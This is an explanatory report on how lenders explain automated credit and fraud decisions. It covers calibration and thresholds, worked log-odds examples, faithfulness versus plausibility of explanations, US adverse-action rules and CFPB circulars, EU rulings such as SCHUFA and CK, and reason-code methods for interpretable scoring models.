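# Explaining Automated Financial Decisions: What Attributions, Rationales and Reasoning Traces Can Establish

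## How a score becomes a decision, and what it means to ask why

Banks, card issuers and other financial firms use statistical models to estimate how likely it is that a borrower will default, a payment is fraudulent, or someone is moving criminal money through an account. These models are probabilistic classifiers, which take in facts about a person or transaction and output the probability that the case belongs to a class such as "will default". The firm then acts on that probability, for instance by refusing a loan or holding a payment. Explaining the decision means giving the reasons for it to someone such as the customer, an employee who has to handle the case, or a supervisory authority. In consumer credit, the law often requires lenders to give reasons.

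These uses are common. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF) surveyed 352 financial firms for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Of these, 57% reported piloting or running AI for fraud detection, 54% for credit risk and underwriting, and 52% for anti-money-laundering and identity checks. The firms volunteered and reported on their own use, which probably inflates the figures, and most of the reported use in credit was still at the pilot or development stage. Of the 130 regulators CCAF also surveyed, 79% rated explainability as critical or important to their objectives, while only half of the firms had adopted methods for it.

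Fraud and money-laundering alerts work like credit decisions until the score triggers an action. A refused borrower then gets a letter, whereas an alert normally goes to an analyst, who needs reasons to decide whether to pursue the case.

### From application to decision

Most credit scores start from a few kinds of information in a credit report. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US nonprofit FinRegLab drafted with a group of banks, lists payment history, utilisation (the share of available credit already in use), length of credit history, the mix of accounts, and new credit. A model uses these to compute a score that ranks applicants by risk. The best-known American scores run from 300 to 850, with higher numbers for safer borrowers.

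A credit score can rank applicants by risk without giving their probability of default. People who score 750 default much less often than people who score 580, but both groups' default rates change with the economy. A lender that uses probabilities to make decisions therefore has to check them against earlier borrowers' outcomes. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, one in five of the applicants it gives a 0.20 probability of default go on to default. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) defines this formally. Let S be the model's score, expressed as a probability, and let m(u) be the share of people scored u who turn out positive (here, who default). The model is exactly calibrated when m(S) = S, except at scores that occur with probability zero.

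*CredWise* (2026), a design for a credit-assessment system, shows the steps in order. A model that combines many decision trees takes in 18 inputs and outputs a raw probability. A fitted S-shaped curve then converts the raw probability into a calibrated one. If the calibrated probability is 0.23 or more, the system predicts default. That figure is the threshold, the probability at which the decision changes. The system also assigns a risk level: low below 0.15, medium from there up to 0.30, high from 0.30 upwards. The two rules don't line up. Applicants at 0.20 and at 0.25 both count as medium risk, yet the system predicts default for only one of them, so the words "medium risk" cannot tell anyone which way the prediction went. (*CredWise* presents the bands as a way to organise its output, and claims no regulatory standing for them.)

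Calibration matters because a threshold limits risk in the way it appears to only if the probabilities are right. Suppose a lender approves everyone below 0.20. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* proves an identity which, in lending terms, reads:

default rate among the approved = average score of the approved + average of (m(S) − S) among the approved

With a calibrated model, the last term is zero and the default rate cannot exceed 0.20, since every approved applicant's score is below that. Now suppose the approved applicants have an average score of 0.12, but their true default rates are ten percentage points higher than their scores. Then 22% of them will default, and the lender has taken on more risk than it thought. If the true rates were lower than the scores instead, the lender would reject people it meant to accept.

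The score is often only one part of the decision. FinRegLab gives the example of a lender that automatically approves applicants who score 700 or higher, rejects those below 600, and does further analysis on everyone in between. Lenders may also apply fixed rules, such as refusing anyone with a bankruptcy in the past two years, and employees may influence the decision. A lender can therefore refuse an applicant with an excellent score for a reason that no analysis of the model would find.

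In the last step, the lender states its reasons. A US lender that refuses credit sends an adverse action notice, which reduces a score that combined all the applicant's information to a few principal reasons. The notice often gives these as reason codes, short standard phrases that each name one factor.

### An example

A small invented model makes it possible to check claims about explanations by arithmetic. It has three inputs:

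log-odds of default = −3.0 + 0.03 × card utilisation (%) + 0.4 × recent credit enquiries − 0.1 × years of credit history

An enquiry is a lender's check of someone's credit report when that person applies for credit. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of default, so a log-odds of zero means an even chance of default. A log-odds of x corresponds to a probability of p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

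One applicant uses 80% of her card limit, has 2 recent enquiries and has 3 years of credit history.

| Term | Her value | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −3.0 |
| Card utilisation | 80% | +2.4 |
| Recent enquiries | 2 | +0.8 |
| Credit history | 3 years | −0.3 |
| Total | | −0.1 |

Log-odds of −0.1 correspond to a probability of about 0.475. The lender's threshold is 0.20 (log-odds of about −1.39), so it refuses her.

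If the model is calibrated, about 525 of every 1,000 applicants who score 0.475 will repay. She is therefore slightly more likely to repay than to default. The lender refused her because her risk of default is higher than it accepts, not because it predicted that she would default.

FinRegLab points out that risk may be lower for people with average credit utilisation than for people who almost never use their credit or have nearly reached their limits. A model with a single fixed coefficient for utilisation cannot represent that pattern. More complex models can, but the reasons for their scores are harder to identify.

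### Four questions behind one word

When the applicant asks the lender why it refused her, she could mean several things, and what people mean by the question tends to vary with their position. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) notes that the builders of a system may want to know whether it works as intended, while someone subject to its decisions may be more interested in whether they were treated fairly or what to do differently next time.

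She might be asking what made the model output 0.475. The table contains the full answer. Utilisation contributed most, enquiries added a smaller amount, and her three years of history lowered the output slightly compared with having no history.

Or she might want to know what would have changed the decision. With everything else unchanged, utilisation of 37% would have brought her just under the threshold. The two enquiries contributed to her score, but removing both would only have lowered her log-odds to −0.9 and her probability to about 0.29, so she would still have been refused. Her credit history counted in her favour, yet 16 years of it instead of 3 would have got her approved. What would have changed the decision also depends on the lender's threshold. At 0.30, removing the enquiries would have been enough, although every figure in the table would stay the same.

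A third question is what makes people default, and the table is much less useful for answering it. Heavy card use may be associated with default because both result from something else, such as losing a job. If the applicant borrows from her brother to pay down the card, the model's output falls at once, but she still owes the money and may be no more likely to keep up her payments. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) distinguish two reasons for analysing a model. An auditor approaches the model sceptically and wants to learn about the model itself, for example whether it satisfies legal norms. A scientist trusts the model enough to use it to learn about the world. They warn against conflating the two, and add that without further assumptions even the scientist learns only about associations, not causes.

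Their running example is about school grades. In a simple model fitted to data from Portuguese schools, each extra point in Portuguese goes with a predicted mathematics grade 0.77 points higher. That is a fair description of an association, but it does not show that extra Portuguese lessons would improve anyone's mathematics. *Learning from learning machines* (2021) makes the same point about explanations computed from a model's internal workings, which it describes as "fundamentally about the model" and not about the world that generated the data. Conversely, illness and divorce may well cause defaults, but the example model has no input for either, so neither can be part of why it output 0.475.

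Finally, she could be asking why the lender uses this model and this threshold at all. She cannot learn that from the formula. Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that understanding why a model's rules are what they are requires an explanation of how the model was developed. According to FinRegLab, lenders consider predictive value when they choose a model's inputs, but they may also consider how easy an input is to explain and how hard it is to put into operation.

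The threshold is also a business choice. A threshold of 0.20 makes sense for a lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, because at that probability the expected loss (0.20 × 4) equals the expected gain (0.80 × 1). *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) derived three thresholds for a single credit-default model, each from a different aim. Matching a historical threshold of 5% gave 0.05, and limiting intervention to 3% of cases gave 0.46. The third aim was to minimize total cost, calculated as the cost of a missed default times the share of defaulters missed, plus the cost of a false alarm times the share of good borrowers flagged. With costs in a ratio of 1 to 20, that gave 0.01. A borrower to whom the model gave a default probability of 0.30 would pass under the 3% limit and fail under the other two thresholds.

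In practice, people confuse these questions. An employee tells the applicant that her card utilisation was too high, which correctly explains her score. She may hear it as advice or as a judgement about how she manages money, though the employee has given no basis for either.

### Kinds of explanation, and two ways to judge them

When a model is a short formula, a lender can read reasons directly from its terms, as in the table above. For a more complex model, the lender can compute a feature attribution, which gives each input a signed number for how much it moved the output from a reference point (the applicant or population used for comparison). A counterfactual explanation describes changes to the inputs that would have changed the decision. A written rationale is prose that an employee or a language model writes after the output exists to give reasons for the decision. A reasoning trace,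 or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its answer. A decision record is whatever the firm stores about the case, such as the inputs, the model version, the score, the threshold and any actions by employees. Researchers call an explanation post-hoc when a separate procedure produces it after the output.

Any of these can convince a reader without describing the model correctly, or the reverse. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that her income was too low for the credit she requested. That is a plausible reason to refuse someone a card, but it is false of this model, which has no income input. Conversely,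 a model that has learned FinRegLab's pattern for utilisation might penalise someone for hardly ever using their cards. A notice that gave this as a reason would be faithful, but many recipients would assume it was a mistake.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination when the stakes are high. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models' explanations of their own answers are plausible by default, and that most evaluations of these explanations test plausibility.

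Asking readers whether an explanation seems right measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that readers who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the model more often when it is right and make better decisions, even though the highlights always misrepresent how the model works.

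Researchers cannot directly observe a complex model's decision process, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains, so they test faithfulness using proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any method to have counterexamples, because explanations lose information by simplifying. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, than whether it is faithful at all.

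One common proxy is erasure, which means removing the input that an explanation ranks as most important and seeing whether the decision changes. In the example model, where the right answer is known, setting the applicant's utilisation to zero lowers her probability to about 0.08. The lender then approves her, so an explanation that ranked utilisation first passes. Setting her enquiries to zero does not change the refusal, so an explanation that ranked enquiries first fails. Enquiries were indeed not the most important input, but it would be wrong to conclude from the failure that they played no part, since they added 0.8 to her log-odds.

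## The reasons owed to a person who is refused credit

A US lender that refuses someone credit must tell her the actual reasons, even if they will puzzle her. An applicant in the European Union may be entitled to an explanation that she can understand and use to challenge the decision. A notice that satisfies one rule can easily break the other.

### United States: the factors actually scored

The US Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added other grounds, including race, religion, national origin and age, and required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over responsibility for the Act in 2011. The CFPB's guidance document *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that requiring reasons has two main purposes.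 It discourages discrimination, because lenders know they will have to explain themselves, and it helps applicants improve their credit standing or point out that the lender relied on wrong information.

The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which implements the Act. They cover refusals, as well as closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant, and must either send its reasons or tell her how to get them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Citing internal standards or saying that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score is not enough. So the lender in the earlier example could not meet its duty by telling the applicant that her default probability was 0.475 and its threshold 0.20, because those figures, though correct, leave out the factors behind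 the score.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notice rules, adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose every principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant, such as the age of her car. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the law requires faithfulness but not plausibility.

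The duty also does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. An applicant can usually guess whether a figure was too high or too low, but not if the model treats both very low and very high card utilisation as risky. "Card utilisation" would then be an accurate reason for refusing either kind of applicant, and someone who had barely used her card might respond by using it even less.

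The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and it leaves lenders some freedom in how they select the reasons. The method they choose can change the content of the notice. For instance, the example applicant's three years of credit history may count against her if the lender compares her with one group of people but not if it compares her with another.

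Because a decision may involve more than a score, the commentary ties the reasons to the stage at which the applicant failed. With FinRegLab's cut-offs, an applicant who scores 580 fails automatically and must get reasons from the scoring model. If an employee turns down an applicant in the middle band, with a score of 650, the reasons must come from both the model and the employee's assessment. If an applicant passes the scoring stage outright but an employee refuses her, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed, even if the model used the same facts. If a fixed rule rejects everyone with a recent bankruptcy, the lender has to name the bankruptcy.

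A similar rule applies to applications with missing information. If the lender has enough data to decide and does so, it cannot later give "incomplete application" as its reason.

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), covers information that lenders obtain from others. A lender that based its refusal on a credit report must disclose this. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the "key factors" that lowered it, in order of effect. The lender normally lists up to four factors, or five if the number of enquiries is one of them. Unlike ECOA's notice duty, which binds only creditors, the FCRA's also applies to employers, landlords and insurers who act on consumer reports.

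Key factors explain a credit score, but ECOA requires reasons for the lender's decision, and the CFPB commentary explicitly provides that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy that duty. Suppose a lender requires two years in the same job and refuses an applicant with a score of 720 because she does not meet that requirement. Her key factors might be high utilisation and a short credit history, which would correctly explain why her score was not higher but had nothing to do with the refusal.

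### The two CFPB circulars

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB stated that a lender's duty to give reasons is the same whatever technology it uses. ECOA does not permit a lender to use a complex algorithm if this leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. The CFPB added that because post-hoc explanations approximate the model, the lender must be able to validate the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models".

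This made explainability a condition of using a model. But the CFPB did not specify how a lender should validate an approximation or how close it has to be.

Regulation B's sample notices have a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit and a space for others. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warns lenders not to tick the nearest item when none fits. If an algorithm leads to a refusal because of the applicant's profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender regards profession as a sign of future earnings. The model used profession, and income is the lender's explanation of why profession matters. The same problem can arise whenever someone groups a model's inputs under familiar headings.

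The CFPB's other example was a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops. Giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague, and the lender would need to add details such as the type of shop or the goods she bought. The CFPB cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited credit lines using behavioural data, including customers' visits to pawn shops and night clubs.

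The CFPB has since withdrawn both circulars in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), a notice published on 12 May 2025. The notice covered 67 documents, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The CFPB page that held the 2023 circular now shows only "Content has been archived".

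The CFPB gave general reasons for the withdrawal and did not single out either circular as mistaken. It wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, it was cutting back its enforcement work, and it saw no strong case that firms had relied on documents that were mostly non-binding. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but said it would not prioritise enforcement against firms that departed from the guidance in the meantime.

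The change in the law is limited because the circulars were statements of policy that imposed no legal requirements on lenders. Much of the 2023 circular restates text in Regulation B. A comment on the sample forms already provides that ticking the closest factor is not enough if the lender did not use that factor. The same comment requires a lender that considers only references from banks to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The duty to describe the factors actually scored has no exception for machine learning.

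Lenders no longer have the CFPB's explicit statement that they must give up a model they cannot explain, or its note about validating post-hoc explanations. A court could still reach both conclusions from the regulation. For now, a lender that relies on a poor approximation of its model has less reason to expect the agency to act against it.

CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule, leaves Regulation B's section on notices and its commentary unchanged. It amends the provisions on discouraging people from applying, on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and on disparate impact, which refers to practices that appear neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group. Regulation B used to state that Congress had intended ECOA to cover such practices. It now states that the Act does not prohibit them unless a lender designs or applies a neutral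 criterion as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC).

Refused applicants therefore receive the same reasons as before, but may be able to do less with them. Suppose a lender's notices keep citing rental history, and the people it refuses for that reason mostly belong to one ethnic group. Under the old text, they could argue that this effect made the practice unlawful unless the lender had a legitimate justification, but now they would have to show that the lender intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact, so the courts may still disagree with the CFPB.

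Rental history is a topical example. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr gave a speech on AI, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), on 16 November. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) lists consumer protection among the areas in which he described dangers. Two days later, PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported a Federal Reserve warning that the rent and employment records lenders use can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. The article adds that a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained her rental record. If it came in a consumer report, the lender has to identify the company that supplied it. A governor's speech creates no new duties, so Barr's did not change the rules on notices.

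### European Union: an explanation that allows a challenge

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The controller, which is the organisation that determines why and how to process the person's data, must provide this information. The GDPR's articles do not mention credit refusals, but two judgments of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, established what this right gives someone whom a lender has turned down.

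The first case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score, a probability that she would behave in a certain way, such as repaying. She asked SCHUFA what the score was based on. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

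If that argument had succeeded, SCHUFA would have owed no explanation of the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. On 7 December 2023 the Court held that it can be. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), an essay on the European rules, this applies when the lender gives the score a determining role in granting credit. The output of a probabilistic classifier can therefore count as a decision even if another company sets the threshold and sends the refusal.

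In the second case, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth ten euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment to rate her credit standing as too poor. CK wanted to know how the firm had reached that result. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that the firm had neither given her meaningful information about the logic involved nor adequately explained why it could not. The Administrative Court of Vienna then had to work out exactly what the firm must disclose, and what should happen if it claimed that the information was a trade secret.

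The Court of Justice replied on 27 February 2025 that the controller has to set out "the procedure and principles actually applied", clearly enough for the person to see what data about her went into the decision and what part they played. Handing over the algorithm or describing every computational step would not be enough, since neither is concise and intelligible. The Court also said that the explanation should let the person understand the decision and challenge it.

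It suggested that a controller could do this by telling the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is roughly what researchers call a counterfactual explanation. For the applicant in the earlier example, it might read, "We would have approved you if your card utilisation had been 37% and everything else had been the same." If she knows that her utilisation was really 30%, she can see that the lender had wrong data and that she was refused because of it. A notice that gave only "card utilisation" as a reason would not have shown her the error or its effect.

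A credit agency may not be able to write that sentence, because the 37% figure depends on the lender's threshold, which an agency that only supplies probabilities might not know. The agency could tell her how much her probability would have fallen with lower utilisation, but without the threshold she would not know whether it was low enough. After the SCHUFA judgment, the company that owes the explanation may therefore have only part of the information she needs.

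Under the Court's ruling, a controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or protected data about other people must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court may therefore be able to compare the explanation with the actual procedure, which the applicant cannot do herself. National law cannot impose a general ban on access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

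### The newer rights, and the British version

Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, deals specifically with lending. It has applied since 20 November 2026, through national laws that member states had to adopt a year earlier. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the lender for human intervention. She can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, which must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also express her view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

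Łukasz Górski, a legal scholar whose work SmarterArticles discusses, points out the importance of the word "involves". The GDPR right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court read this broadly in the SCHUFA case, but a person still has to show that her case qualifies. In FinRegLab's middle band, an employee looks at every application that scores between 600 and 700. A lender could argue that these decisions are not solely automated and so fall outside Article 22, but it would find it much harder to argue that the assessment involved no automated processing.

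Article 86 of the AI Act adds a third right, which applies to decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of output from certain high-risk AI systems. These include systems for evaluating creditworthiness but not those for detecting fraud. The decision must have legal effects, or affect the person to a similar degree in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She may then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right therefore covers the rest of the lender's procedure as well as the model.

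Article 86 may add little in consumer credit, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the right it grants. Its timing is also less settled than the directive's. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the article applies from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, including the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Article 86's practical effect on lenders therefore depends on whether the postponement is adopted and how it is worded.

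The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its domestic law after leaving the EU, including the right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that give firms more room to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. As safeguards, firms must tell the person about the decision and allow her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. British courts may take the SCHUFA and CK judgments into account, but do not have to follow them.

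### What each text demands

| Provision | Accuracy | Intelligibility | Means to contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Specific, principal reasons that describe the factors actually considered or scored | No duty to describe how or why a factor counted | None in the notice rules |
| FCRA key factors | Factors that counted against the person, in order of their effect on the score | A short list, normally of up to four | A right to dispute errors in the credit report |
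| GDPR Article 15(1)(h), after CK | The procedure and principles actually applied | Concise, intelligible and in plain language | The explanation must enable a challenge; Article 22 adds human intervention |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Logic and risks of the processing, and its effects on the decision | Clear and comprehensible | Human intervention, a chance to respond, and a review |
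| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Clear and meaningful | None in the article itself |

US and EU law are closest on accuracy. The American commentary refers to factors "actually" scored and the Court of Justice to principles "actually" applied, so a convincing explanation that does not match the model would fail under both. None of these provisions prescribes a test for distinguishing such an explanation from an accurate one. With a complex model, the lender has to rely on an explanation method, and the applicant has to trust that it works.

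US and EU law differ on what the applicant should be able to do with the explanation. Suppose a lender writes to the woman in the example: "Reasons for refusal: card utilisation; number of recent enquiries." That would probably be enough in the United States, since the notice lists the two inputs that raised her score and the lender need not elaborate. It would not satisfy the CK judgment, because the lender has told her which data it used but not how it used them. Suppose instead that the lender writes only that it would have approved her at 37% utilisation. This is close to what the Court of Justice suggested, but it leaves out the enquiries, so the notice would be unlawful in the United States if they were a principal reason.

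An American lender must send a rejected applicant either the reasons or a notice of the right to request them, even if the applicant hasn't complained. European rights to an explanation generally depend on the person requesting one, so people who don't know about these rights, or don't think asking will help, may never receive an explanation.

### Whether the European right is hollow

Several researchers doubt that the European right delivers what the Court promised. An essay by SmarterArticles collects their criticisms from papers published in 2026. Górski argues that technical explanations amount to a "regulatory fiction". Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber reviewed the academic literature meant to connect the law with methods for explaining AI, and found that most of it fails to do so. The essay also reports that three researchers in Germany argue that the most popular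 explanation methods cannot show a person whether the decision about her was wrong, because of the methods' mathematical nature. It concludes that firms may end up giving explanations that are correct and legally defensible but almost useless to the people who receive them.

The review by Fresz and colleagues is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it may appear. If scholars have failed to connect two fields, lenders will find little help in their papers, but lenders may still be able to write a useful explanation.

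The mathematical argument is harder to dismiss, because the Court tied the explanation to the ability to challenge a decision. The example applicant has the whole formula and the exact contribution of each input, which is a better explanation than any real borrower is likely to get. Yet she can't tell from it whether the refusal was a mistake in her case. If the model is calibrated, just over half of the people with her score will repay, and the table doesn't show whether she is one of them. It also doesn't show whether 0.03 is the right coefficient for utilisation, since she would have received an equally exact table if the lender had fitted the model badly and arrived at 0.06.

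But a decision can also be wrong because the lender had the wrong balance for her card, counted someone else's enquiries as hers, or used information it was not allowed to use. Explanations can expose these errors if they state which data the lender used and what values it had. The CK judgment explicitly requires the lender to say which data it used. The Court also suggests explaining how different data would have changed the result, which helps to show whether an error was large enough to matter. The American duty is less useful for finding errors, since a phrase such as "card utilisation" does not reveal that the lender had the wrong figure.

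The right also looks more substantial when compared with the answers the two claimants first received. SCHUFA told its claimant that the lender was responsible for the decision and that the details were secret. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK too little information and no adequate justification for withholding the rest. After the two judgments, an agency whose score plays a determining role can no longer avoid the duty by pointing to the lender, and a claim of trade secrecy must go before an authority or a court.

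The Consumer Credit Directive relies less on the explanation itself. A borrower can respond in her own words and ask for a review, so she doesn't have to prove from the explanation that the lender was wrong. She might say that her utilisation was high for one month because she had paid for a funeral, which the model has no input for. Whether this helps her depends on what the reviewer can see and is allowed to change. An employee who has only the same score and threshold will probably refuse her again.

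## Scoring models whose reasons can be read from the formula

A lender whose model is a short formula can meet its legal duty to give reasons by subtraction. It first chooses a reference point with which to compare the applicant it refused. For each input, it subtracts the reference value from hers and multiplies the difference by the input's coefficient. It then ranks the results and reports the largest as reason codes. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, write each input's contribution as

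E = b × (x_D − x_A)

where b is the coefficient, x_D is the declined applicant's value and x_A is the reference value. The contributions of all the inputs add up exactly to the gap between the two log-odds, so the method involves no approximation.

Traditional scorecards work in the same way, but with bands instead of raw values. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The lender divides each input into bands, such as utilisation above 75%, and computes a "weight of evidence" for each band, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share of defaulters in the band to the share of non-defaulters in it. If the top band holds 30% of defaulters but only 10% of non-defaulters, its weight is ln 3, or about 1.1. The lender multiplies each weight by a regression coefficient to get the band's contribution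 to the score, then subtracts these contributions to find its reasons.

### The choice of reference point

The earlier table implicitly compared the example applicant with someone who had no card use, no enquiries and no credit history. That is why her three years of history seemed to count in her favour. Hardly any real applicants fit that description, so lenders compare people with a more realistic reference point.

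The CFPB commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to choose the reasons a lender gives for denying credit. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

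Suppose the lender's average applicant uses 40% of her card limit and has 1 enquiry and 10 years of history, while applicants who only just pass average 60%, 0 enquiries and 4 years.

| Input | Her value | Contribution against all applicants | Contribution against marginal approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 80% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Recent enquiries | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Credit history | 3 years | 0.7 | 0.1 |
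| Total gap in log-odds | | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Utilisation is the leading reason in one column and enquiries in the other, although the applicant, the formula and the decision are the same. FinRegLab reports that some lenders use a third method, which measures how far the applicant fell below the best achievable score. With this method, the lender doesn't have to redo the calculation when it moves its threshold. If the example model counts at most 30 years of history, the contributions become 2.7 for history, 2.4 for utilisation and 0.8 for enquiries, so any of the three inputs can be the leading reason, depending on the method.

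A notice with room for four reasons would list all three inputs whatever the reference point. But if the model had twenty inputs, the reference point would affect which ones the notice listed, and a contribution as small as 0.1 would probably be left out.

Each of these rankings describes the model correctly. The comparison with marginal approvals arguably fits the applicant's question best, because she wants to know why she did not pass when those applicants did. According to FinRegLab, many lenders draw their reference group from approved applicants for this reason. But this comparison would make enquiries her leading reason, and removing both enquiries would still leave her above the threshold.

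Even when the comparison is restricted to people who barely passed, the leading factor can depend on which of them are chosen. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue payment) and 53% utilisation. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who barely passed, the delinquency contributed most to her worse score. Compared with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like hers, and whose mean utilisation was 27%, her use of revolving credit contributed most.

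Nair and colleagues mention another candidate, the nearest point at which the lender would have approved her. It would show her the smallest change she needed, but it differs from one applicant to the next, so a lender may struggle to justify it to several customers at once. Nair and colleagues leave the choice open, so a lender could choose the candidate that gives reasons that are easier to defend.

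### Curves, interactions and constraints

In the example formula, each extra point of utilisation adds the same amount to the log-odds. A generalised additive model drops this restriction by giving each input its own curve:

log-odds = constant + g₁(utilisation) + g₂(enquiries) + g₃(history)

Subtraction still works. An input's contribution is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the height at the reference value.

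*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) describes how one popular version, the explainable boosting machine, learns these curves. The algorithm fits a small decision tree using one input, fits another to the remaining errors using the next input, and keeps cycling through the inputs, sometimes for ten thousand rounds. The sum of all the trees for one input is its curve, which the lender can plot and check.

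Suppose the curve for card utilisation is U-shaped, with a value of 0.8 for someone who never uses her card, 0.2 at 30% utilisation and 2.4 at 80%. The non-user's contribution relative to someone at 30% is 0.6, so "card utilisation" may well be one of her principal reasons. The reason "card utilisation too high" would be false, and FinRegLab warns lenders about this mistake.

Some additive models also have terms that depend on two inputs together, which can capture, for instance, that heavy card use is more worrying in someone who is also applying for credit elsewhere. With such a term, the formula no longer determines how much each input contributed. Adding a term of 0.005 × utilisation × enquiries to the example widens the gap between the applicant and the average applicant by 0.6, because the term equals 0.8 for her and 0.2 for the average applicant. If the lender first changes her utilisation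 to 40%, the term falls by 0.4, and the remaining 0.2 is attributed to enquiries. If it changes her enquiries first, 0.4 is attributed to enquiries and 0.2 to utilisation. Nair and colleagues average the two orders, so each input receives 0.3. This is a sensible convention, but the formula doesn't require it. The same averaging, extended to any number of inputs, gives the Shapley value, on which many explanations of complex models rely.

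Interaction terms can also be hard to interpret. Schwartz and colleagues trained an explainable boosting machine on loans from Lending Club, a former peer-to-peer lending platform. The separate curves for income and loan size looked reasonable, but the joint term suggested that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans. The joint term only corrects the two curves, so the model may not have rated the first group as riskier overall. Including as many as nine interaction terms improved one measure of accuracy by at most 0.4%, so a lender could reasonably leave them all out.

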